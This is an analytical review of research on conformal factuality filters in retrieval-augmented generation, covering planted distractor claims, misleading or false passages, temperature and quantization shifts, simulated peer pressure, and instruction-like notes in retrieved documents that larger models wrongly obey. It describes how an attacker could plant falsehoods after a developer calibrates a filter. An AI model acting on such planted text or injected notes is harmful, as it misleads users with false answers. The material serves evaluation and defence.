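Chen and colleagues measured the effect by planting distractor claims in test answers. They used three sets of questions: requests for biographies, about 1,000 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 Google queries. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrote true claims as plausible false ones. Its instructions suggested small errors, such as a slightly wrong number or date. One example it received changes "Canberra" to "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

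GPT-5-nano then checked each new claim for plausibility, with the question and the reference text in its prompt, and rewrote any that failed. It also received its earlier attempts so it would not repeat them.

A claim counted as false if the reference text contradicted it or did not support it, so a true claim could be counted as false. Another example in the instructions changes the designer of the Eiffel Tower from Gustave Eiffel to Stephen Sauvestre. Sauvestre was the architect who reworked the engineers' original design, so the changed claim is partly true, but a filter that kept it would still count as having failed.

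Chen and colleagues replaced 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers and left the calibration answers unchanged. This "clean" calibration set still contained the model's own mistakes. They ran the experiment with each of three small language models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B) and also tried verifiers based on entailment.

As the share of planted claims rose, empirical factuality dropped sharply below the target for all three language models and all three sets of questions. The paper plots this drop but gives no exact figures. On the mathematics problems, empirical factuality fell quickly even when only 10% of the true claims had been replaced.

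Chen and colleagues attribute the steeper fall in mathematics to small numerical changes, which are hard to spot. The reference texts probably contributed too. The verifier had the person's Wikipedia page for a biography and a passage containing the answer for a Google query. For each mathematics problem, it had a summary of the definitions, theorems and formulas needed, written by GPT-5-nano, which was told not to solve the problem. A verifier can check a date against a Wikipedia page, but it usually has to redo a calculation to catch a wrong step.

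Raising the target could bring empirical factuality back up, but only if the target were very high, and with a large loss of power. A developer who wanted 80% factuality might get it by setting the target at 95%, but would have to label answers containing distractors to find out whether 95% was high enough.

If the threshold stays the same, replacing true claims with false ones can only lower empirical factuality or leave it unchanged, because the swap can make a good answer fail but cannot make a bad answer pass. The experiment could therefore show only how far factuality would fall, which depends on how many planted claims the verifier lets through. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* describes a similar test with deliberately false claims, in which language models that rated claims against the reference text were generally more robust than the alternatives, although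 entailment models let through the smallest share of false claims.

### Why a few distractors do so much harm

The guarantee treats an answer as a whole, so one surviving distractor is enough to make it fail. Suppose an answer has *k* claims, each of which is replaced by a distractor with probability *r*, and the filter keeps each distractor with probability *s*. Any given claim then becomes a surviving distractor with probability *rs*. If the claims are independent of one another,

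P(no distractor survives) = (1 − rs)^k.

The table shows the percentage of ten-claim answers in which no distractor survives.

| Claims replaced | Filter keeps 5% of distractors | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 78 | 60 |
| 25% | 88 | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| 50% | 78 | 60 | 26 | 6 |

If one claim in ten is a distractor, a filter that catches half of them leaves only 60% of ten-claim answers free of distractors. If one claim in four is a distractor, that figure is 26%. Longer answers do worse, and at 20 claims the 60% falls to 36%.

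These figures leave out the model's ordinary mistakes. If these mistakes independently introduce errors into one answer in ten, as a 90% target allows, the 60% and 26% become 54% and 24%. To keep the overall rate at 85% or better, the filter would have to delete about 94% of the distractors when they make up a tenth of the claims, and about 98% when they make up a quarter.

The independence assumption matters because a verifier may do badly on some subjects and well on others, so the distractors it keeps may be concentrated in the same answers. In an extreme case, it might keep every distractor in half of the answers and none in the rest. It would still keep half of the distractors overall, but 67% of answers would have none left at a 10% replacement rate, and 53% at 25%.

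Chen and colleagues' method of inserting distractors has the opposite effect. They replaced a set proportion of the true claims in each answer, so at the 10% rate an answer with ten true claims gets exactly one distractor. If the filter catches half of the distractors, only 50% of such answers end up free of them. The formula gives 60% because it includes the chance that an answer gets no distractors.

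The probability *s* also depends on the threshold. A stricter filter keeps fewer distractors, but if the verifier cannot distinguish them from true claims, deleting 95% of the distractors also means deleting 95% of the true claims. Real verifiers do better, but the calculation shows why factuality can recover at very high targets while power collapses.

### Calibrating on another model's answers

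The labelled answers can differ from the new ones even if nobody adds distractors. In a second test, Chen and colleagues set the threshold using GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each set, with Mohri and Hashimoto's hand labels. They then applied it to answers from three much smaller models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M. For comparison, they also set the threshold using 50 answers from the small model being tested.

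With the GPT-4 answers, empirical factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest in mathematics. Some entailment verifiers seemed robust to the change, but they kept few true claims and were not robust with Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers must calibrate with the same answering model and verifier they will use in practice.

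That advice is sound, but the model was not the only thing that changed between the tests. GPT-4 had answered from memory, while the smaller models had reference texts. The checking also differed. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and accepted subjective statements. The automatic judge that labelled the newer answers looked for support in the reference text and was told to reject ambiguous claims. Any of these differences could have moved the threshold. Calibration sets of 50 answers also produce unstable thresholds. Even with perfectly matched data, the success rate at a 90% target has a standard deviation of about four percentage points across such sets.

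Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, tested filters on much longer runs, using medical questions and requests for short biographies. They drew 2,000 test questions in sequence from two groups and gradually changed the proportion drawn from each. With a 90% target, the standard filter achieved 81% to 83% on the medical questions and about 88% on the biographies.

The group-based method of Cherian and colleagues did not solve the problem. It achieved about 94% on the medical questions but kept no more than 40% of the claims, and on the biographies it achieved only about 72%. Hu and colleagues also calibrated both methods on the earlier half of a set of real chatbot prompts and tested them on the later half, where both were below the target most of the time.

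CoFact, their own method, gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the current ones. The weight of an example *Z*, which consists of a question, its answer and the claims in that answer, is proportional to

r_t(Z) = D_t(Z) / D_0(Z),

where D_t describes how often such examples occur at time *t* and D_0 how often they occurred during calibration. The software estimates this ratio as new questions arrive, without needing to know which of the new claims are true. It then sets the threshold from the weighted examples. In the simulated tests, this brought empirical factuality to between 89% and 90%. The filter kept about 72% of the medical claims, compared with 91% for the standard filter, and 75% of the biographical claims, compared with 78%. On the real prompts, CoFact came close to the target after about 150 questions.

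This repair works if the labelled examples include cases like the new ones. If medical questions become more common, for example, the method can give more weight to the labelled medical answers. But it assumes a limit on how much more common any kind of case becomes, so it cannot handle cases that never occurred during calibration. If a misleading page causes a kind of error that the labelled answers lack, reweighting those answers cannot correct for it.

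### Changed settings and social pressure

Two studies from 2026 changed only the conditions under which the model answered a fixed set of questions. Both used multiple-choice or classification tasks, in which conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a filtered text. The method keeps every option whose probability exceeds a calibrated cut-off, and coverage is the share of questions for which the set includes the right answer. The studies therefore measure coverage rather than empirical factuality, but the guarantees for both depend on the same assumption of exchangeability.

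In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two settings that developers often adjust after calibration. One is temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. The other is quantization, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

A change in temperature can push the right answer out of the set without changing the order of the options. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the second is correct, and the calibrated cut-off is 28%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100%. They become about 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%, which puts the correct option below the cut-off.

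Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models at three levels of precision and four temperatures. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, they fixed the deployed models at a low temperature and the lowest precision. The target coverage was 90%. Calibrating with the same settings gave 90.2% coverage, while calibrating with other settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

The effect of mismatched settings varied widely by model and task. On CommonsenseQA, an easier multiple-choice test, average coverage with mismatched settings was 82.7%. On MobileActions, which tests commands for a phone, it stayed within a few points of the target. In some combinations of model and task, the mismatch raised coverage. Nobody could predict from the settings alone how much a change would lower coverage. Using the strictest requirement from all the calibrated settings restored coverage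 in nearly every case, but made the sets larger.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, ran an experiment that is closer to distraction because it changed the text in the prompt. They calibrated four open models answering alone, then showed them an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to about 74%. When the invented models disagreed with one another, coverage rose slightly. Once each model had its own cut-off, Gemma-2-9B still met the target under pressure, but the other three did not.

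Reweighting the calibration questions does not help here, because the questions have not changed, so every weight would be equal. Treating the conversation as part of the input does not help either if an attacker chooses the conversation, because the attacker can change it after seeing how the developer calibrated the system.

Claim filters could have the same weakness if the verifier is a prompted language model. Its scores may shift when a developer changes the temperature or compresses the model, and several retrieved pages that repeat one falsehood might influence it much as unanimous peers do. Hu and Su mention retrieval as a similar attack route, but neither study tested retrieved passages or claim filters.

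### Does this refute the guarantee?

Supporters of filtering can reply that these experiments do not disprove the theorem, because each one violated its assumption of exchangeability. Hu and Su accept that this is true of their own results. Mohri and Hashimoto warned in 2024 that the guarantee may not hold if, for example, the questions change drastically, and they pointed to statistical methods for handling such changes.

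The reply is correct about the mathematics, but how closely real systems meet the condition remains in dispute. A company that answers questions from a stable set of manuals can come fairly close to meeting it by labeling a random sample of real answers. On the open web, pages change after calibration, and anyone who wants to plant a falsehood can wait until the developer has set the threshold.

The change does not have to be drastic. In the mathematics test, replacing a tenth of the true claims caused a rapid fall. Doula and Mühlhäuser found their largest losses without changing the questions or the trained models.

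The filter also gives no warning when its guarantee no longer holds. Nobody labels the claims in normal use, so the filtered answers can look the same whether 90% or 60% of them are free of false claims, and the developer has to label new answers to find out. A sample of 100 would easily reveal a fall from 90% to 60%, but a fall to 85% could be mistaken for chance. To describe the guarantee honestly, the developer would therefore need to state which model, settings, documents and period the original labelled answers came from.

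### From planted claims to misleading passages

Chen and colleagues put no false passages in the prompt, so their experiment does not show how often a deployed RAG system would produce claims like the planted ones. Earlier results give a rough idea. Amiraz and colleagues found that when a hard distractor passage appeared beside the gold passage, models failed to answer correctly between 7% and 14% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. This is close to the lowest rate of planted claims, although the models may have abstained on some of those questions. When the supplied context supported a wrong answer, the models that Jin and colleagues tested repeated it 58% of the time, which is above the highest rate of planted claims. But both figures are for short questions, and in a biography with ten claims, a passage with the wrong date of birth may affect only one of them.

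The planted claims were selected for plausibility, so they may also be harder to catch than a model's natural errors. But GPT-5-nano judged what a model like itself might write, which may differ from the mistakes Qwen or Llama would make after reading a misleading passage.

GPT-5-nano also supplied the truth labels. As a check, two graduate students independently labelled 200 claims from the biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model labels claims about as well as an individual human annotator. With only 200 claims, the differences between these rates could easily be due to chance.

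The agreement rates do not show that the labels are accurate, because two people who each marked a random 85% of claims as true would agree almost 75% of the time. An error in a single label can also change the verdict on a whole answer. Noisy labels are unlikely to explain why factuality fell as the researchers planted more claims, because the researchers used the same judge throughout. But the noise does make the exact factuality levels less certain, particularly in mathematics, which the human check did not cover.

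The assumption of perfect retrieval probably makes the filter look better than it would in practice, where the verifier may have only the passages that misled the answering model. Researchers have begun to test conformal filters with real searches. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies one to a system that searches several times, rewriting its query and accumulating evidence as it goes. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), a language model decides after the initial search whether to search again. Both studies measure how much of the answer remains after filtering and how often the retrieved evidence supports the remaining claims. They do not assume perfect retrieval, but their results concern faithfulness to that evidence rather than factuality.

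## Whether stronger models resist distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found that a hard distractor lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score by about half as many points as the smallest Llama model's. If that trend continued, distraction would gradually become rare as models improved.

Stronger models should resist distractors better. They interpret text more accurately, so they should be less likely to repeat a wrong answer that a passage mentions only to deny. They have also learned more facts in training, which helps when a false page contradicts one of them.

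But stronger models don't resist every distractor. The passage about the 2007 broadcasts of *One Piece* had the maximum distracting effect on both the largest and smallest models. Even a model trained on more text has no record of Germain's hot-dog contest to check the page against. Developers also train models to follow instructions and use the documents they receive, so a more capable model might follow a bad document more closely.

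### Seven models on NoisyBench

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published NoisyBench, which combines eleven existing tests. Three cover retrieval (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique), three cover reasoning, three cover alignment (such as social bias), and two cover tool use. Each of the 2,766 problems comes in four versions: on its own, with random documents, with random chat history, and with a hard distractor that resembles the problem but doesn't help solve it. Where a test had no hard distractors, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote them, and a filter removed any that changed the answer or gave it away.

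On most of the tests, a model gets several attempts at each problem, often eight, and succeeds if at least one is correct. These scores are therefore higher than the success rate for a user who gets a single answer. The table shows how the percentages on the retrieval tests changed when hard distractors were added.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
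| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.4 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 31.7 | 75.8 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 8.1 |

Whether Gemini-2.5-Pro or gpt-oss-120b was more robust to distractors depended on the test. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost less than two points on SealQA but 51 on MultihopRAG, while gpt-oss-120b lost 23 points on SealQA and fewer than five on MultihopRAG.

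The MultihopRAG results look odd. Five models scored between 65% and 84% without distractors but only 26% to 33% with them, while the other two stayed above 60%. Lee and colleagues ran only those two through the hosting company Together AI, so a difference in set-up might explain part of the gap. Qwen3-30B scored 28% in this comparison but 61% in their training experiments, on the same test with hard distractors and before any training. They may have used a different version of the model, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat Gemini's fall from 84% to 33% as typical.

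### Where the 80% figure comes from

The paper's abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven, and it depends heavily on the type of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the eleven scores,

H = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁),

which gives very low scores a lot of weight. On one of the tool tests, where a model has to complete a shop's customer-service tasks, the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. This test is especially strict because a task counts only if every attempt succeeds. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to only 0.49. A single score therefore makes up about 72% of the denominator.

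The harmonic mean fell 80.6%, from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary mean of the same scores fell about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. The table compares the two means for every model, from no distractor to hard distractors.

| Model | Fall in harmonic mean (%) | Fall in ordinary mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.3 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 34.2 | 24.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 35.4 | 26.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 38.3 | 28.9 |
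| Qwen3-30B | 40.5 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.9 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.6 | 44.7 |

The four strongest models lost less than the three weakest by either measure, so capability seems to help. But among those four, Gemini-2.5-Pro had both the best score without distractors and the largest drop. Even the smallest loss, about a fifth of the mean score without distractors, would matter in practice.

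Lee and colleagues also argue that random text alone can make a model misaligned. Some of their results support this. For example, random chat history lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7 on questions about whether a model shows a survival instinct. Two large drops they cite on BBQ, a test of social bias, are weaker evidence because they come from runs with hard distractors. In those runs, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chat history 84.0 and 85.0.

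### What size changes

Models from different companies differ in training as well as size, so Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more robust, but most of the improvement came between four and eight billion parameters. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had nearly identical results.

Size can also have opposite effects on different kinds of distraction. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied contextual entrainment, the boost that a token gets from having appeared in the prompt. They measured it with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

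Δ(token) = logit(token | with context) − logit(token | without context).

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Germany after reading that it is Munich. False statements like this raised the logit of the false answer by an average of 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters, but by only 2.30 in the largest model, which had 13 billion. When the context was just a random word, such as "Calculator", the increase in that word's logit grew from 0.82 in the smaller model to 1.97 in the largest. An increase of Δ multiplies a token's odds by e^Δ relative to any token whose logit stays the same. Relative to such tokens, the largest model was therefore still about ten times as likely to give the false answer after reading the false statement, and about seven times as likely to give the random word after reading that word.

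Kukreja and colleagues fitted the trend with a power law,

E(N) = a × N^b,

where E is the boost and N the number of parameters. The exponent *b* was −0.33 for false statements and −0.13 for true statements on a related subject, but +0.09 for irrelevant sentences and +0.22 for random words. A model ten times as large would thus show about half the boost from a false statement and about 1.7 times the boost from a random word. A second family of models showed the same pattern.

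They suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they know, and that only copying applies to a random word. They did not check this by looking inside the models. They also used older models with at most 13 billion parameters and very short prompts. For RAG, the improvement with false statements probably matters more than the deterioration with random words, because a word like "Calculator" is not a plausible answer to a question about capitals.

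Text that resembles an instruction is a more serious problem for larger models. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to carry out a task, such as a translation, on a document containing three leftover notes like "Output as JSON". A model passed only if it completed the task, kept the right format and ignored all three notes. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3's pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. These two models also differ in architecture, so size may not explain the whole difference.

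Su and colleagues think larger models try to work out the document's structure and then mistake the notes for requests. The proprietary models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, generally did better, but none was fully robust. Unlike a distractor passage, a leftover note need not make a false claim or suggest a wrong answer. Still, the results show that following instructions better can make a model less reliable when it reads retrieved text.

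### Longer reasoning and agents

Many recent models improve their answers by writing out more reasoning. To see whether this helps with distractors, Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on two others, including Musique. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every test.

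Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the cause of both the longer answers and the errors. But, as with attention, the error could come first and lead to the longer answer. To show that length causes the errors, researchers would have to set the amount of reasoning themselves.

Su and colleagues made a more direct comparison by switching reasoning on and off. Reasoning made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at ignoring the leftover notes, but it helped three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and had 30, 80 and 235 billion parameters in total. One model that improved was smaller than one that got worse, so total size alone can't explain the difference.

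*TRIO* (2026) provides a more extreme example. Search-R1, a system that reasons as it searches, received five passages, some of which the researchers had swapped for results ranked around 1,000th. The share of Musique questions it answered exactly fell from 15.3% with one swapped passage to 1.4% with three, while a competing method called DRAG fell only from 11.3% to 10.7%. On another set of questions, Search-R1 fell only from 19.2% to 16.0%. Swapping passages may also have removed evidence needed to answer the questions. The Musique result shows that a reasoning system can be fragile, but it doesn't establish that reasoning caused the drop.

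Lee and colleagues turned models into agents by giving them tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools improved the models' scores when there were no distractors. But with random documents, random chats or hard distractors, the agents did worse than the same models without tools, even though an agent can look for more evidence when a passage seems doubtful.

Lee and colleagues suggest three reasons: the agents trusted whatever their tools returned, carried early mistakes into later steps, and based further searches on misleading text, which brought in more irrelevant material. The comparison of overall scores doesn't show how much each contributed.

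### When the passage is false

Careful reading can protect a model from most of the distractors above, but not from a false passage that plainly answers the question.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For each question, they gave the model the most common misconception as its only retrieved text. Standard RAG answered 15.0% of the questions correctly.

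Their own method, Context-Driven Decomposition, raised this to 62.0%. It uses a prompt that takes the model through five steps:

1. Give the answer that the retrieved text supports.
2. Give the answer that the model would have given from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the statement responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

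The difference between 15% and 62% shows that the model often had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it. However, the researchers didn't test these questions without context, so they can't say how many answers the model already knew. The wrong answers may include refusals and hedged replies as well as misconceptions.

In a larger test, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 2,250 questions, once with the original passages and once with passages altered using another prompt, for example by changing a name or a date. The five-step method raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1% with the altered passages but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% with the original ones. At those rates, the method improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of questions come with altered passages.

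A simpler prompt, which told the model to use the context but override it when it conflicted with established facts, reached 73.5% on the altered passages. That one instruction produced about 70% of the improvement. Chen, Qian and colleagues also tried to save computation by using the five steps only when a separate check found a conflict. This raised accuracy to 68.5%, one point more than using the steps on the same number of randomly chosen questions would give, so the check did little to identify the cases where the method would help.

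The test of altered passages was repeated on three Claude models. With standard RAG, Haiku 4.5, the smallest, scored 79.0%, Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.0%, and Opus 4.6, the most capable, scored 79.4%. All three scored higher than Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemini had written the alterations, so they may have been especially effective against it. Comparing the Claude models with each other avoids that problem, and greater capability made almost no difference among them. The five-step method added between two and five points.

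### A mixture of true and false passages

A real search often returns correct passages alongside false ones. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested how GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B handle such mixtures, using 100 TruthfulQA questions. Without retrieval, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. The table shows how often each model, when given three passages, missed questions it had answered correctly without them.

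| Passages | GPT-4o (% wrong) | Llama-3.1-8B (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| Two correct, one false | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| One correct, two false | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| Three false | 56.8 | 56.3 |

GPT-4o resisted false passages better than Llama as long as a correct one remained. It scored eight points lower with two false passages than with three correct ones, while Llama scored about 17 points lower. When every passage was false, both models failed on more than half of the questions they could otherwise answer. The stronger model may have been better at choosing between sources, but this didn't help when none was right. With so few questions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

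The most surprising figures are in the first row, where passages meant to be correct made both models lose around 40% of the answers they had known. Yigit-Sert retrieved these passages automatically from Wikipedia, and some may have lacked the evidence needed. The ratings of the models' wording also suggest this. On a scale from 0 for a hedged answer to 2 for an assertive one, wrong answers based on three false passages averaged about 1.6 points more than wrong answers based on correct passages. The latter must therefore have averaged about 0.4 or less, so most were hedged. The false passages did more damage than the error rates suggest, because they also made the models' wrong answers more assertive.

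### Following the context too closely

The prompt also affects whether a model can use its own knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that was told to answer only from the supplied context and to say when it lacked enough information. Software altered the retrieved passages by changing names or numbers or adding negations. It could not alter every passage, so the results below count only the changes it made. The second column covers only questions the model answered correctly with the original passages.

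| Altered passages (of three) | Correct answers lost (%) | Answers repeating an altered detail (%) | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

When the model lost the correct answer, it usually didn't repeat the false one. With all three passages altered, it abstained in 63% of cases and repeated an altered detail in only 15%. These categories overlap because the model sometimes quoted a false detail and then said it lacked enough information. The rows also contain different mixes of questions, since some passages were easier to alter than others, and the test had only 37 distinct questions.

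Fasolino also tested the model with three true but irrelevant passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, even though it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly when asked to use its own knowledge without documents. Abstaining suits strict mode, but in truth mode the instruction would keep the model from giving answers it knew.

Distraction therefore results partly from developers' instructions. If a prompt tells a model to rely only on the documents, a more capable model's extra knowledge gives it little protection, because following the instruction means ignoring that knowledge.

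### Whole documents and newer models

Evidence from newer models is more encouraging. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-5-mini, gemini-3.5-flash and grok-4.3 on 270 questions about long documents. It added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each, either on a similar topic or chosen at random. Software and human reviewers checked that the similar documents didn't contain the answer. The random documents were about as long as the similar ones, so comparing the two separates the effect of a similar topic from that of a longer prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

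| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and two similar | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and four similar | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Source and four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

Four similar documents lowered the scores of gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 by about six points each, and both drops are statistically significant. Gemini-3.5-flash's score fell by less than one point. Similar documents hurt gpt-5-mini more than random ones did, but the other two models showed no consistent difference.

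These losses are far smaller than many of those on NoisyBench, but better models may not be the main reason. Luo and colleagues chose documents for their similarity to the source document, rather than for suggesting a wrong answer to the question. One company's annual report, for example, may resemble another's without suggesting a wrong answer to a question about a particular figure. Luo and colleagues also did not test false documents.

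The most recent models in these experiments include the three in MUDDLE, along with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. None was released in autumn 2026, so the results can't show how large the effect is for the newest models. To find out, researchers would need to give old and new models the same hard distractors and false passages, with the same instructions.

In MUDDLE, gpt-5-mini failed on 23.7% of the questions with only the source document in the prompt, and on 29.3% with four similar documents added. Even if a future model ignored the similar documents completely, most of its failures would remain, and a filter would still have to deal with any that contained false claims.

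## Whether a verifier can tell plausible falsehoods from facts

A conformal filter with a poor verifier can meet its target only by deleting many true claims. Researchers have reached very different conclusions about which verifiers are good enough. In one set of tests, small entailment models did as well as much larger language models. In another, an entailment model had to flag every correct answer to catch 95% of the false ones.

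### Scoring a claim

Chen and colleagues tested three scores based on entailment and one based on a prompted language model:

- Document-level entailment: a model with 184 million parameters reads the whole reference text together with the claim and estimates how likely the text is to entail it.
- Conservative entailment: a model with 356 million parameters compares the claim with each sentence of the reference. The claim passes if at least one sentence entails it and none contradicts it.
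- Average entailment: the same model makes the same comparisons, and the software averages the scores of all the sentences that are not neutral.
- Model confidence: a language model reads the reference, the question and the claim, and writes a score between 0 (false or unsupported) and 1 (stated in the reference or deducible from it).

A verifier that checks a claim against one sentence at a time can miss support spread across several sentences. If one sentence introduces Lincoln and the next begins "He was born in Kentucky", neither sentence alone entails that Lincoln was born in Kentucky. A document-level model can combine them, but it has to find the relevant words in a long text.

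Prompted models did better when the prompt asked for a number instead of true or false. This is probably because of how a conformal filter sets its threshold. If the verifier can only give 0 or 1, an answer has a candidate threshold of 1 when even one of its false claims is scored 1. Once more than about a tenth of the labelled answers are like this, a filter with a 90% target has to delete everything. Averaging five scores for each claim also helped. Asking the model to reason step by step or quote its evidence did not reliably help.

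Larger language models were not reliably better verifiers either. Llama models improved with size, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes did better than larger ones, and the SmolLM2 family showed no pattern.

### Biographies and mathematics

On biographies, document-level entailment matched or beat the confidence scores of language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The task suits entailment models well because a claim counted as true if the person's Wikipedia page supported it, which is almost exactly what these models estimate. GPT-5-nano labelled the claims using instructions that closely resembled those given to the prompted verifiers, so any bias in the labels should have favoured the language models.

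On mathematics problems, the prompted language models kept more of the true claims and left fewer answers empty. Empirical factuality was similar for all the verifiers, and document-level entailment preserved more useful answers with some models. The references for these problems did not include solutions, and entailment models are not built to calculate.

Chen and colleagues conclude that entailment verifiers "consistently outperform" language models. Their biography results support this better than their mathematics results do. The comparison also covers only mistakes models made on their own, without any distractor claims.

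### Catching 95% of hallucinations

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a different guarantee, using verifiers that flag whole answers instead of deleting claims. Sinha used about 600 hallucinated answers to set the threshold so that a verifier would flag a new hallucinated answer with 95% probability. This guarantee does not limit false alarms, so the important result is the share of faithful answers flagged by mistake.

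The detector averaged three scores: the similarity in meaning between the answer and the closest sentence in the retrieved text, the probability that the text entails the answer, and the share of words they have in common. For comparison, Sinha asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge some of the same answers.

| Verifier and test | Hallucinations caught (%) | Faithful answers flagged (%) |
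|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores, Natural Questions | 95.8 | 0 |
| Averaged scores, HaluEval | 94.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HaluEval | not given | 7 |

On HaluEval, the entailment score also flagged 100% of the faithful answers when Sinha used it alone. This is surprising because the score separated faithful from hallucinated answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81. That means a randomly chosen faithful answer scored higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

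Faithful answers had a mean entailment score of 0.93 and hallucinated ones 0.42, but most hallucinated answers scored close to either 0 or 1. Those near 1 were the hardest to detect. To catch 95% of hallucinated answers, the detector had to flag every answer that scored below about 0.999, including virtually all the faithful ones.

A simplified model shows how a good AUROC can go with so many false alarms. Suppose that a share *h* of false answers is hard, meaning that their scores have the same distribution as those of true answers, and that the verifier scores every other false answer below all the true ones. The AUROC is then 1 − h/2. To catch a share *c* of the false answers, the verifier first flags all the easy ones and then has to flag some of the hard ones. Since it cannot tell hard false answers from true ones, it flags the same share of both:

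false-alarm rate = (c − 1 + h) / h,

or zero if this is negative.

| Hard share of false answers | AUROC | False alarms at 80% caught | At 90% caught | At 95% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Sinha's data resemble the last row. If nearly all the hallucinated answers score close to 0 or 1 and the mean is 0.42, about four in ten must score close to 1. The model then predicts an AUROC of 0.80, almost the same as the measured value. It also predicts false alarms on 88% of faithful answers.

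The measured rate was even higher, at 100%, so overlap alone cannot explain it. About 5% of the hallucinated answers must have scored higher than nearly all the faithful ones. The two groups may differ in some other way that affects the entailment score, such as length or wording, but Sinha does not examine this.

### Was the judge tested at the same catch rate?

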